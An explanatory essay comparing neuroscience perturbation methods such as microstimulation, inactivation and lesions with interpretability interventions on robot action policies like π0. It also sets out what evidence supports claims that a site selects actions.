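# What perturbation experiments on the motor system teach the interpretability of action policies

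## Action policies, motor systems and the tools that perturb them

In a perturbation experiment, a researcher changes something inside a working system and observes how its behaviour changes. Neuroscientists have studied movement this way since the nineteenth century, first by passing electric current into the brain and in the last two decades by shining light on it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, now run similar experiments on the networks that control robots. They overwrite part of a network's internal activity during a task and observe how the robot's arm moves.

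Both groups often want to know where the system performs action selection, which means choosing which of several available actions to carry out. Selecting an action differs from preparing the chosen movement and from executing it. A monkey or a robot that faces a cup and a plate has to choose one, plan a path for the hand, and then move. Disturbing any of these stages can send the hand to the wrong place, so an experimenter cannot tell from a misdirected reach alone which stage was disturbed.

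### A policy in a loop

A policy is a trained network that maps observations, and sometimes an instruction, to actions. For a robot arm, the observation is usually a few camera images plus the current joint angles, and an action is a set of target positions for the joints and the gripper. The robot carries out the action, the scene changes, and new images go into the network. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, in which this loop repeats.

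The feedback loop between a policy's actions and its observations complicates experiments. If a researcher briefly perturbs the policy's output, the next image shows the arm in the wrong place, and the policy may correct for it. The outcome of a rollout therefore depends on both the intervention and everything the policy did in response.

Many policies generate a "chunk" of future actions at once. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that generates 50 actions at a time. On robots that take 50 commands a second, they executed 25 of these actions before running the network again, so it received new observations every half second. On slower arms, they executed 16 actions over 0.8 seconds. Between runs the robot acts open-loop, meaning that new camera images cannot alter its movement. *SmolVLA* (2025), which introduced a much smaller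 policy of the same name, describes two alternatives. The policy can compute a new chunk at every control step, which makes it responsive but takes a lot of computation, or it can compute the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. Chunking limits the time resolution of perturbation experiments, because perturbing a single run of π0 affects about half a second of movement.

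### Inside a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a model that reads images and text and outputs motor commands. Google DeepMind announced its latest VLA in November 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). π0 is a good example to study because it is well documented and later models keep much of its design.

An encoder turns each of two or three camera images into a sequence of tokens, each of which holds a vector, a long list of numbers. The instruction likewise becomes a sequence of text tokens. All of these tokens enter a transformer, a network of stacked layers. Each token position has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions, then a small feed-forward network transforms what is at each position, and both add their results to the stream.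 A researcher who overwrites the stream at one position at layer 10 therefore erases everything the earlier layers had added there, but later layers can still retrieve information from positions the researcher left alone.

The VLM pathway is the part of a VLA that processes the images and the instruction. In π0, it is initialized from PaliGemma, an openly available vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The action expert, a separate set of about 300 million weights, turns the pathway's output into motor commands. Its tokens hold the joint angles and the 50 actions being generated. Both parts have 18 layers and are connected only through attention.

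Information flows one way, from the VLM pathway to the action expert. Action tokens can attend to the image and instruction tokens, but not the reverse, and *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) kept this arrangement in the next model. A change inside the VLM pathway can therefore affect the action expert within the same run of the network, but a change inside the action expert can affect the VLM pathway only through the next image, which shows the arm in a different position.

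π0.5 has a further step that matters for action selection. Given a broad instruction such as "put away the dishes", the model first writes out a subtask in words, for instance "pick up the plate", and then generates actions for that subtask. In symbols, with *o* for the observation, *l* for the instruction, *s* for the subtask and *a* for the chunk of actions, the model computes

p(a, s | o, l) = p(a | o, s) · p(s | o, l)

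The instruction *l* does not appear in the term for the actions, so it can affect them only through the subtask. Part of the choice can therefore be read as a line of text, but a subtask such as "pick up the plate" does not specify which plate, which hand or which grip.

Other VLAs join the two parts differently. SmolVLA's expert takes its information from the first half of the VLM's layers, and it alternates layers that attend to the VLM with layers in which the action tokens attend to each other. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), the widest comparison so far, covers five VLAs and one small policy without language. One of the five, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate action expert. The places where a model might select its actions therefore differ from one policy to the next. The two-part design is still common, though. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a version with a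 4-billion-parameter VLM and an 860-million-parameter expert that still issues commands 50 times a second, and *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) follows the same design.

### From noise to a chunk of commands

The action expert does not write its 50 actions straight down. It starts from random numbers and refines them over a few steps, by a method called flow matching. Training goes as follows. Take a chunk of actions *A* from a human demonstration and a chunk of random noise *ε* of the same size. For any τ between 0 and 1, mix them:

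A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 this mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated chunk. The straight line from one to the other has the constant direction A − ε. The network receives the mixture, τ and the observation, and training minimises the squared error between its output *v* and A − ε.

When the robot is running there is no demonstration to aim at. The expert begins with fresh noise and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the way:

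A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v

Suppose the right command for one joint is 0.8 and the noise happens to be −0.4. The direction is 1.2, each step adds 0.12, and after five steps the value stands at 0.2. (The π0 paper prints the training target as ε − A, which has the wrong sign for its own update rule. That target suits a clock that runs from noise at τ = 1 down to clean actions at τ = 0, the convention in *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026).)

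The network learns an average direction, given the scene and the half-finished actions. If the demonstrations sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the starting noise can influence which side the policy takes, so part of the "choice" comes from a random draw rather than from any component of the network. In π0, the VLM pathway runs once per chunk and the action expert runs ten times, so anyone intervening in the expert has to decide whether to do so at one step or at all ten. On a consumer graphics card, Black and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds for encoding three images, 32 for one pass over the observation, and 27 for all ten passes of the action expert.

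### The motor system

The nervous system has no component as clearly separated as an action expert. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) review its anatomy in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, drawing mostly on work on monkeys and other primates. The anatomy is easiest to follow from the muscles upwards.

Every command to a muscle goes through pools of motor neurons in the spinal cord. Several routes lead down to them. The older ones start in the brainstem, at the base of the brain, and in mice the circuits there give access to components of a movement such as a reach or a grasp. A newer route, the corticospinal tract, starts in the cortex, the brain's outer sheet. Many of its fibres come from primary motor cortex and from premotor cortex, just in front of it, and some end only one or two connections away from a muscle. Dexterous and visually guided movements depend on this tract. But the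 brainstem routes overlap with it enough to compensate for some injuries, so removing a region may not reveal what it normally does.

The basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain, form a loop with the cortex and send nothing directly to the spinal cord. Frontal cortex excites the striatum, the loop's input stage. The output nuclei inhibit the thalamus, a relay that excites the cortex. When activity in the striatum quiets the output nuclei, the thalamus can excite the cortex again. Researchers have long studied the pathways through this loop as a possible site of action selection. The cerebellum is part of another loop with the cortex and receives copies of outgoing motor commands. In a VLA like π0, a disturbance in the action expert affects only what is downstream of it until the next image arrives. In a brain, almost every stage has a return path, so a disturbance in primary motor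 cortex can return to the areas that feed it during the movement.

The standard way to distinguish choosing a movement from preparing and making it is the delayed-response task. A cue indicates which movement to make, the animal must hold still during a delay, and a go signal then prompts the movement. Monkeys typically reach from a central point to one of several targets, and mice lick to the left or right. During the delay, after the cue has ended, the activity of neurons in motor areas predicts the coming movement.

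One explanation for why preparatory activity does not move the limb is that it cancels out on the way to the muscles. If a muscle's drive is the firing rate of one cell minus that of another, both cells can fire faster by the same amount without changing the drive. A large population has many combinations of activity that leave the drive unchanged, and Almani and colleagues cite evidence that preparatory activity stays within them. Around the go signal, the activity undergoes a large shift that is much the same whichever movement follows, and it moves into combinations that do drive muscles.

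The task separates preparing a movement from making it rather well. It is weaker at separating choosing from preparing, because an animal that has seen the cue may have made its choice before the delay begins. Activity that predicts a lick to the left could be a remembered choice, a prepared lick, or both. A VLA has no such delay. The same run of the network that selects the plate as the target also specifies the 50 commands for reaching it, and the next run can change the target half a second later. The order of computation across layers and denoising steps takes the place of elapsed time.

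### Ways of interfering

Intracortical microstimulation (ICMS) passes small currents through an electrode tip in the cortex to activate nearby cells and fibres. Optogenetics gives chosen neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that light can excite or silence them within milliseconds. A small injection of muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, silences the surrounding tissue for hours. Neuroscientists call this temporary silencing by light or drug acute inactivation. A lesion destroys the tissue and so inactivates it permanently.

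Researchers have three main tools for perturbing networks. Adding a direction means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, which strengthens whatever that vector represents. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation injection overwrites a policy's activations during a task with activations recorded in another episode.

Adding a direction roughly corresponds to stimulation, and ablation to silencing. A lesion corresponds to a permanent ablation. Injection has no real counterpart in the brain, because nobody can record the activity of an entire motor area during one movement and reproduce it in the same cells during another.

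| | Motor system of an animal | Robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Current and drugs affect whatever lies within reach; light can pick out a type of cell | Any single number, at any layer and token position |
| Timing | Milliseconds for current and light, hours for muscimol, no end for a lesion | Any layer of any denoising step, though the effect on the robot comes out in chunks |
| Completeness of recording | A sample of neurons from a few areas; strengths of connections mostly unknown | Every activation and every weight |
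| Repeating the same trial | Never exactly, since the animal learns, tires and shifts about | Exact in principle in a simulator, with the same starting scene and the same noise; approximate on a physical arm |
| Change in the system afterwards | Other circuits compensate and connections change, over seconds to months | None in the weights, if training has stopped; only the altered scene carries a trace |

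Researchers can usually record more of an action policy, and run more trials on it, than neuroscientists can with a biological motor system. The action expert of π0 processes 50 action tokens through 18 layers in each of ten denoising steps, with 1,024 values in the stream for each token. That comes to about 9.2 million values per chunk, and a researcher can save them all. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts. In some of their simulated tests, they started all 50 episodes of a task from the same arrangement of objects and compared conditions on it. Their main test on a physical arm had 23 to 26 rollouts per condition, which is closer to what neuroscientists work with.

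### Whether access is enough

Chris Olah, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the optimistic case in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Olah professes to know little about actual neuroscience and lists six reasons why networks should be easier to understand than brains:

- Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, without noise or fatigue.
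- They have all the connections and also their strengths.
- Networks reuse the same weights in many places, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study. Human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, and the early layers of one well-studied vision network have about 1,000.
- Researchers can build an input from scratch to excite a given neuron, which helps to tell what the neuron responds to from what merely tends to accompany it.
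- They can ablate neurons, set them to chosen values or edit single connections.
- Everyone can study the same network, whereas no two brains share a neuron.

Most of this holds for VLAs, and one of Olah's examples is itself about a policy. Researchers ablated features in a game-playing agent so that it could no longer detect one particular enemy, and its other skills stayed intact. Weight reuse helps less in VLAs. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, and π0's expert also reuses its weights at each denoising step, but the expert still has 300 million weights, too many for anyone to study neuron by neuron.

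Access to a system does not guarantee an understanding of it. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording treated a simulated microprocessor as if it were a brain, one in which they could see and alter everything. They disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran old video games and found some whose loss stopped only one game, but it would have been a mistake to call these the transistors "for" that game. The result was a warning to neuroscientists about their methods, and it applies equally to anyone who ablates parts of a VLA and infers their functions from what breaks.

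This is the main reason to take lessons from neuroscience despite the advantages on Olah's list. Anyone who studies a large network has to decide what the meaningful unit is, and single neurons have turned out to be a poor choice in both brains and language models. Neurons in motor cortex respond to mixtures of movement parameters and time, and neurons in language models respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs, so both fields have turned to patterns across many neurons. Neuroscientists have also had longer to learn how a clean-looking perturbation can mislead. A VLA doesn't have to work like a brain for these lessons to apply. If anything carries over, it is a set of rules about which conclusions follow from which interventions.

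*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account of the 2026 Cosyne conference, describes a keynote in which Olah told neuroscientists that language models are easier to study than brains and asked them to join in the work. The attendee accepted the technical argument but doubted that it suited the audience, since many of the people who have stayed in neuroscience did so because they want to understand animals.

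Artificial networks may be just as useful to neuroscience as neuroscience is to interpretability. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) notes that there is little evidence that neuroscience's standard analysis tools find what they are supposed to find, and proposes testing them on artificial networks. If a researcher builds a network in which selection happens in a known place, they can tell when a perturbation experiment locates it elsewhere and measure the error.

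## Stating what a claim about action selection asserts

A researcher who writes that "this layer is where the policy selects its actions" could mean that a classifier can predict the next action from the layer's activations, that ablating the layer makes the robot fail, or that the layer determines which object the arm reaches for. These claims need different experiments, and it is easy to make one of them after testing only another.

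Here, a site is any part of a system that a researcher singles out, such as a brain area, a layer or a direction in the residual stream. Suppose a robot faces a cup and a plate and picks up the plate. The table lists five claims about a site in the robot's policy, from least to most ambitious.

| Claim | Experiment that supports it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The site carries information about the action | Predict "cup" or "plate" from activity at the site, on new trials | A good decoder with plenty of data does no better than chance |
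| 2. Disturbing the site changes the action | Silence or ablate the site and compare with undisturbed trials | The action stays the same, although the silencing was complete and no other part took over |
| 3. Driving the site can produce the action | Impose the activity that goes with "plate" while everything else calls for "cup" | The arm still goes to the cup, or any equally strong activity also sends it to the plate |
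| 4. The site normally produces the action | Show that this activity occurs on ordinary trials and that the action changes when one blocks or swaps it | The ordinary action does not depend on this activity, or the activity appears only when a researcher imposes it |
| 5. The site selects among actions | Show that both actions are still open in the site's inputs, and that changing its content switches the action but leaves the robot able to perform either | An earlier site already holds the final choice, or the disturbance merely spoils the movement |

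A claim can be true even if the one before it is false. For example, cutting a robot's power changes its actions, but the power supply carries no information about cups and plates. The second and third claims are also independent of each other.

Evidence for the first four claims does not establish the fifth. The firing of spinal motor neurons predicts movement, silencing them paralyses the muscle, driving them contracts it, and every ordinary movement goes through them. The first four claims are therefore true of motor neurons, but the neurons only carry out movements that other circuits have selected. Much the same is true of the last layer of an action expert. Grant and colleagues make the fifth claim when they conclude that the VLM pathway selects the goal, so the first four kinds of evidence would not be enough to support their conclusion.

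### Information that the system may not use

The first claim is the easiest to test. Researchers train a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, to predict something from a network's activations. Grant and colleagues trained probes on the late layers of each VLA to predict which category of prompt it had received, for instance the correct instruction, an empty one or a negated one, and the probes were right more than 99% of the time. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. With the ordinary instruction it succeeded in 26, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

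So the network held information that the robot's behaviour did not reflect. But the probe result does not show that the network represented a task it should avoid, because a classifier can pick out negated prompts from a trace of the word "not" alone.

π0.5 does make some use of its prompts. With no instruction, its success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on a suite of pick-and-place tasks with varied objects, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on a suite in which ten different goals share one scene. A negated instruction still names the object and the action, and the policy may use only those words. Robot demonstrations mostly show people doing tasks, so "do not" may never have made any difference in training. The negation experiment is therefore poor evidence that π0.5 does not use language, though it is good evidence that the policy does not use negation. Grant and colleagues describe their prompts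 as very basic and call for tests with more complex instructions.

Brains also contain information that behaviour does not reflect. In *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation in visual cortex, Cicmil and Krug (2015) give the example of neurons that respond consistently to depth cues which produce no coherent impression of depth.

For decisions, neuroscientists often measure a neuron's choice probability. They show an animal the same stimulus many times, sort the trials by what the animal chose, and compute

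CP = P(r₁ > r₂)

where r₁ is the neuron's spike count on a random trial that ended in one choice and r₂ its count on a random trial that ended in the other. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing is unrelated to the choice.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) measured choice probability in two areas of the monkey brain. The monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report its direction. The average choice probability was 0.54 in the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area where most neurons respond to a preferred direction of motion, and 0.70 in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which is involved in planning eye movements. Activity in LIP also ramped up or down faster when the motion was stronger, as expected of a circuit that adds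 up evidence.

LIP therefore looked like a good candidate for the place where the monkey decides. But the comparison is somewhat biased toward LIP. According to the paper's methods, the MT figure was measured while the monkey viewed the motion, and the LIP figure in a 400-millisecond window just before the eye movement, when the monkey was presumably already planning where to look.

### Necessity and its limits

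A site is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if activating the site is enough to bring the behaviour about. Inactivation tests the first and stimulation the second. Katz and colleagues went on to test necessity by injecting muscimol into each area, next to electrodes that confirmed the neurons had fallen silent. They fitted the monkeys' choices with the curve

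P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

where P is the probability of choosing one target and x the strength of the motion towards it. The slope β measures the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and α measures any bias towards one target. Silencing MT reduced sensitivity by 68.5% over six sessions. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change, and did not shift the bias either. The area with the stronger decision signals mattered far less.

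A control task showed that the drug had an effect. Two targets flashed briefly, and the monkey could look at either remembered position for a reward. Silencing LIP on one side of the brain reduced choices of the target on the opposite side by 8.88% on average. LIP therefore met the test for the second claim when nothing favoured either target, but not in the task where the motion determined the right answer.

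The effect of removing a VLA's instruction also depends on the task suite. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of trials on the suite with varied objects, but in only 12.0% on the suite where ten goals share a scene. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* notes more generally that when a brain area is found to be dispensable, the finding holds only for the conditions tested.

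Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, challenged the result for LIP. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as the earlier study, in four monkeys, and analysed the first hundred trials separately. In those trials, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced side less often. Early in the sessions with a clear effect, they were right about 60% of the time when the evidence favoured that target and 80 to 100% when it favoured the other. The bias then faded over a few hundred trials, although the neurons stayed silent. The researchers concluded that a brain area can play a causal role in a decision without being necessary for it.

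Katz and colleagues had looked for such compensation within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections missed many of the relevant neurons, and that the more conspicuous motion display gave the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time. The 2016 experiment still rules out the strong claim that this task depends on the silenced part of LIP, but LIP may contribute to the decision when it is working normally. An ablation that has no effect in a VLA is similarly ambiguous because later layers can sometimes compensate for the missing component.

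A positive result can also mislead, as it did with the simulated chip in Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). The chip had 3,510 transistors. Removing any one of 1,565 of them made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three video games. The remaining 385 included transistors whose removal stopped only one game.

These parts look specialised, but they belong to simple circuits such as adders, and a game fails if it happens to need the damaged circuit. An engineer would not expect the pattern to hold for a fourth game.

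The measure was also coarse, because a game either started or did not. Success rates in robot experiments have the same weakness. If ablating a layer stops a robot from picking up plates but not cups, the layer might select plates, or it might help shape the grip for a thin rim. Jonas and Kording recommend isolating a single function where possible, for example by having the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. For a policy, that could mean comparing two tasks that need the same movement and differ only in the target object.

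### Permissive and instructive roles

Even a clean demonstration that a site is necessary for a behaviour does not show what kind of contribution the site makes. Its role is permissive if it must be active for the behaviour to occur but its content does not determine which behaviour occurs, and instructive if its content does determine which behaviour occurs. *Permissive and instructive causality*, a paper on mental health, illustrates the difference with a door and a billiard ball. An open door lets people through without determining who goes or when, whereas the speed and angle of one ball determine where the next one rolls.

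The classic experiments on area MT show how to separate the two. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, trained monkeys to judge the direction of a cloud of moving dots. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random, so the researchers could make the task harder by lowering the percentage that moved together. Destroying a small part of MT raised the percentage a monkey needed to judge the direction three- to eightfold. The damage affected only the opposite half of the visual field and left the monkey's ability to see stationary patterns intact.

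This is a specific deficit, but Newsome and colleagues noted that it did not settle what MT contributes. MT might play only a permissive role, supplying a steady, nonspecific drive to another area that holds the signals for judging direction.

They answered this with stimulation, in experiments with C. Daniel Salzman as lead author. MT suits this method because neighbouring neurons prefer the same direction and form small columns. The researchers chose sites where the preferred direction stayed constant along the electrode's path. On half the trials, in random order, they passed a current of 10 microamps at 200 pulses a second for as long as the dots were visible. If MT had only a permissive role, the current might make the monkeys better or worse at the task overall. If the content of MT's activity mattered, the current should push their judgements towards the direction the stimulated neurons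 preferred.

The judgements moved as the instructive account predicts. Newsome and colleagues tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30. At 29 of those, the monkey chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. The current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction at one site, and another 20.1% at a second. In one case, stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart moved judgements in opposite directions. The effect weakened greatly or vanished when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered.

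This is strong evidence for an instructive role, but more limited evidence of sufficiency. The current biased the monkeys' judgements without fully determining them, and it had no significant effect at 32 of the 62 sites. The monkeys were also already looking at moving dots and expecting to make a choice. The experiment therefore shows that activity in MT can influence a decision in progress, which is a weaker claim than that it can produce the whole behaviour by itself.

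In a network, researchers can test for an instructive role more directly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a formal account of the interchange intervention, which sets part of a network to the value it would have had on a different input. Write F(x, s) for the action a policy produces when its input is x and the site holds activity s, and S(x) for the activity that normally arises there. The ordinary action is then F(x, S(x)). Take a second input x′, say one that calls for the cup instead of the plate, and compare:

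- F(x, 0), the action after ablating the site
- F(x, S(x′)), the action after swapping in the site's activity from the other input

If ablation ruins the action but the swap doesn't change it, the site's role is permissive, at least for this pair of inputs. If the swap makes the arm reach for the cup, the site's content is instructive. Ablation alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Activation injection applies the same logic throughout a rollout, which is more complicated because the input keeps changing as the arm moves.

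Nobody can swap activity like this in a brain, so neuroscientists need other methods. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, varied how long they silenced the primary visual cortex of mice. Brief silencing severely impaired the mice's ability to detect faint stimuli, but the ability returned during sustained silencing. This recovery fits a permissive role because it happened while the area's own signals were missing. Recovery alone doesn't prove a permissive role, because another circuit may have taken over an instructive one, which is how Jeurissen and colleagues interpret the recovery in their monkeys.

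### From producing an action to selecting it

Area MT has an instructive role in judging motion, but this does not show that the monkey's choice is made there. Newsome and colleagues varied the positions of the two targets between experiments, so a given direction of motion did not always go with the same eye movement. Stimulating MT therefore probably changed the evidence about motion, not the motor command. They left open where the brain turns that evidence into a decision.

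To support the fifth claim, a researcher has to work out how the effects of disturbing the choice itself would differ from those of disturbing the evidence or the movement. Work on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control eye movements, offers an example. In a common model, the animal commits to a choice when accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. If evidence arrives at rate v and the threshold is B, the decision takes about B/v. Raising the threshold by b adds a delay of b/v, which is longer when the evidence is weaker. A problem with executing the eye movement should instead add about the same delay on every trial.

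In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, silencing the colliculus slowed decisions in the pattern that a raised threshold predicts. With the weakest motion, the delay was about five times the delay in simply starting an eye movement. The monkeys' choices also became more sensitive to the strength of the motion, which a slower eye movement would not explain. These results are much better evidence about commitment to a choice than a drop in accuracy would be. The question is not settled, because another group that silenced the colliculus found biased choices without signs of a higher threshold.

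A similar test for a robot policy would examine the robot's errors. If a disturbance affects selection, the robot should make complete, competent reaches for the wrong object, more often when the scene and instruction only slightly favor the right one. With only one object on the table, the same disturbance should have little effect. If a disturbance affects execution, the robot should reach clumsily whether there is one object or two.

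### Whether general principles add anything

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the history of neuroscience with that of interpretability and draw out five principles, plus a preliminary one about measurement:

- Every conclusion depends on how the researcher measured.
- The unit of explanation, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, is a hypothesis to test.
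- Information that a system represents may not be information that it uses.
- Showing that a component matters does not show what it does.
- Knowing what each component does still leaves open how they depend on one another.
- Researchers should check what stays the same across conditions and versions of the system, and revise the unit of explanation if necessary.

Two of these distinctions are already in the five claims. The difference between represented and used information separates the first claim from the rest, and the difference between mattering and having a particular role separates the second from the fourth and fifth. Hu and colleagues illustrate the second distinction with the zebra finch, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts song but destroying that region disrupts it only temporarily.

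The principle about units is useful because all five claims assume that there is a site. In a policy like π0, the random noise at the start of each chunk can influence which way the arm goes, and the rest of the choice may build up gradually over many layers. A search that tests one layer at a time would then find many sites with small effects, and the researcher might mistake the one with the largest effect for the selector.

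If two parts of a system can each select the action, silencing either one alone will have no effect. A researcher who tests them only separately will take these negative results to mean that action selection depends on neither part. Silencing both at once would reveal the mistake.

Checking what stays the same across models is especially useful for VLAs, because they differ so much. On the same suite of tasks with varied objects, success rates after the instruction was removed were 96.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.0% for SmolVLA. A single claim about how VLAs use language would be wrong for one of them.

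Hu and colleagues illustrate their principles with published results and do not apply them to a new case, so it is hard to say how much difference the principles would make in practice. They also give little guidance on which result should make a researcher abandon a claim. The principles are mainly useful here for making the five claims more precise. For example, "Layer 10 selects the action" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that activity at the instruction tokens in layer 10 of π0.5's VLM pathway determines whether the gripper closes on the cup or the plate in scenes that contain both.

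## What electrical and optical stimulation do to motor cortex

In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig passed weak currents through the exposed cortex of dogs and saw muscles twitch on the opposite side of the body. Most physiologists at the time believed that the cortex did not respond to electricity. Stimulating different spots moved the forelimb, the hindlimb and the face, and David Ferrier soon mapped the cortex of monkeys in a similar way. These experiments are evidence that stimulating a site can produce a movement. But the site is hard to define without knowing which cells the current excites, and for more than a century nobody could watch those cells respond.

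### How far a current reaches

The classic measurements are those of Stoney, Thompson and Asanuma (1968), in *Excitation of pyramidal tract cells by intracortical microstimulation*. They worked in the motor cortex of cats, on cells whose axons run down towards the spinal cord, and measured how much current it took to make a cell fire from different distances. The threshold rose with the square of the distance:

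I = k r²

Here I is the current in microamps, r is the distance in millimetres, and k is a constant that is smaller for cells that are easier to excite and averaged about 1,300 for these cells. A current of 10 microamps therefore reaches √(10/1,300) mm, or about 88 micrometres, and 40 microamps reaches about 175. Quadrupling the current thus doubles the radius and multiplies the volume by eight. If a cubic millimetre of cortex holds 50,000 neurons, about 140 are within reach of the smaller current and about 1,130 are within reach of the larger one.

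The constant k varies widely between cells, so published estimates of how far stimulation reaches disagree. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* cites a reach of up to 400 micrometres for a single pulse of 40 microamps. Capaday (2022), in *Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns*, gives a reach of about 500 micrometres for 70 microamps. These figures imply a k of 250 to 280, which describes cells that need about a fifth as much current to excite as Stoney's average.

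The formula suggests a ball of active cells that grows with the current. Testing this was difficult because the stimulation voltages swamp the tiny signals neurons produce. The Harvard Gazette's *Neural response to electrical currents isn’t localized, as previously believed* (2009) describes how Mark Histed, Vincent Bonin and Clay Reid got around this by watching the cells through a microscope during stimulation. They had put a chemical into the cortex of mice that brightens when calcium rises inside a cell, as it does whenever the cell fires.

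Even the weakest currents activated a sparse scatter of neurons, some of them far from the electrode, rather than a ball of neurons around its tip. Stronger currents filled in the gaps. When Histed and colleagues moved the tip by 10 micrometres, less than the width of one cell, about the same number of neurons responded, but they were entirely different neurons. If the current had been exciting cell bodies, most of the same cells should have responded again. The researchers concluded that the current excites axons in a tiny region around the tip, and that impulses travel along these axons to cell bodies elsewhere. Histed compares the tissue to a box of unwound yo-yos, in which a pencil touches a few strings that lead to disks all over the box.

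*Stoney vs Histed* (Kumaravelu, Sombeck and colleagues, 2022) found both Stoney's square law and this scatter in a computer model of a small column of cortex with realistically shaped neurons, although the two seem incompatible. As the current rose, it started impulses in a larger volume, as Stoney's results suggest. The active cell bodies stayed within about the same volume but filled it more densely, as in Histed's mice. In the model, the current never excited a cell body directly.

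A stimulation site is therefore better described as a bundle of axons than as a group of neighbouring cells. Stimulation can still help locate a function. In the experiments on area MT, a small shift of the electrode could reverse the effect on a monkey's judgements, so a scattered population can have a local bias. The evidence for the location came from this change in behaviour, and a radius calculated from the current would not have been enough.

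### Pulse trains and spread across synapses

One weak pulse rarely moves a limb. Researchers usually give a train of pulses, often 200 to 350 a second, because the effects on the next cell in the chain add up. Suppose each pulse depolarises a target cell by 1 millivolt and the effect decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. After many pulses spaced T milliseconds apart, the peak depolarisation is

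1 / (1 − e^(−T/10)) millivolts

At 333 pulses a second, the pulses arrive 3 milliseconds apart and the depolarization peaks at about 3.9 millivolts. At 20 pulses a second, the peak is barely above 1 millivolt. A cell that needs 3 millivolts to fire will fire during the fast train but not the slow one, even though every pulse is the same.

Trains of pulses can activate cells across synapses, including cells that the current does not activate directly. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* describes several such effects. Single pulses in the ventral premotor cortex can excite neurons in primary motor cortex that project to the spinal cord, and trains in primary motor cortex excite the spinal motor neurons themselves. The second effect makes the limb move, so an experimenter who wants a movement needs activity to spread across synapses, but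 it is difficult to confine that spread to the pathway of interest.

The sum above leaves out inhibition. A pulse also excites inhibitory neurons, and in motor cortex a brief burst of firing is typically followed by a much longer pause, so faster trains do not always spread activity further. Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin (2018), in *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex*, imaged the whisker area of the cortex in anaesthetised rats. Single pulses and short trains both produced activity spanning a few millimetres. During the sustained part of the response, a high-frequency train produced weaker activity over a smaller area than a slower train of the same duration.

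Each pulse in a train also fires the same axons almost simultaneously, whereas neurons in a moving animal fire at irregular and partly independent times. These synchronous volleys favour targets that receive many inputs from the stimulated axons, so two sites can receive identical trains and pass on quite different signals.

### The dispute over long trains

Most maps of motor cortex come from short trains of electrical pulses, lasting tens of milliseconds or less, which produce twitches. Researchers raise the current until a muscle or joint moves, then record which one it was. *Spatial Distribution of Cortical Output Zones Affecting Combinations of Forelimb Muscles*, which reviews the earlier work, reports that the cortical cells projecting to a single spinal motor neuron can occupy a region as large as 6 by 3 millimetres. The regions for different muscles overlap.

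In *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002) lengthened the stimulation to half a second, about as long as a monkey takes to reach for something. In awake monkeys, this produced coordinated movements of many joints instead of twitches. At the best-known site, which Graziano, Taylor and colleagues describe in *A map of complex movements in motor cortex of primates*, stimulation opened the monkey's mouth, shaped its hand into a grip and brought the hand to the mouth.

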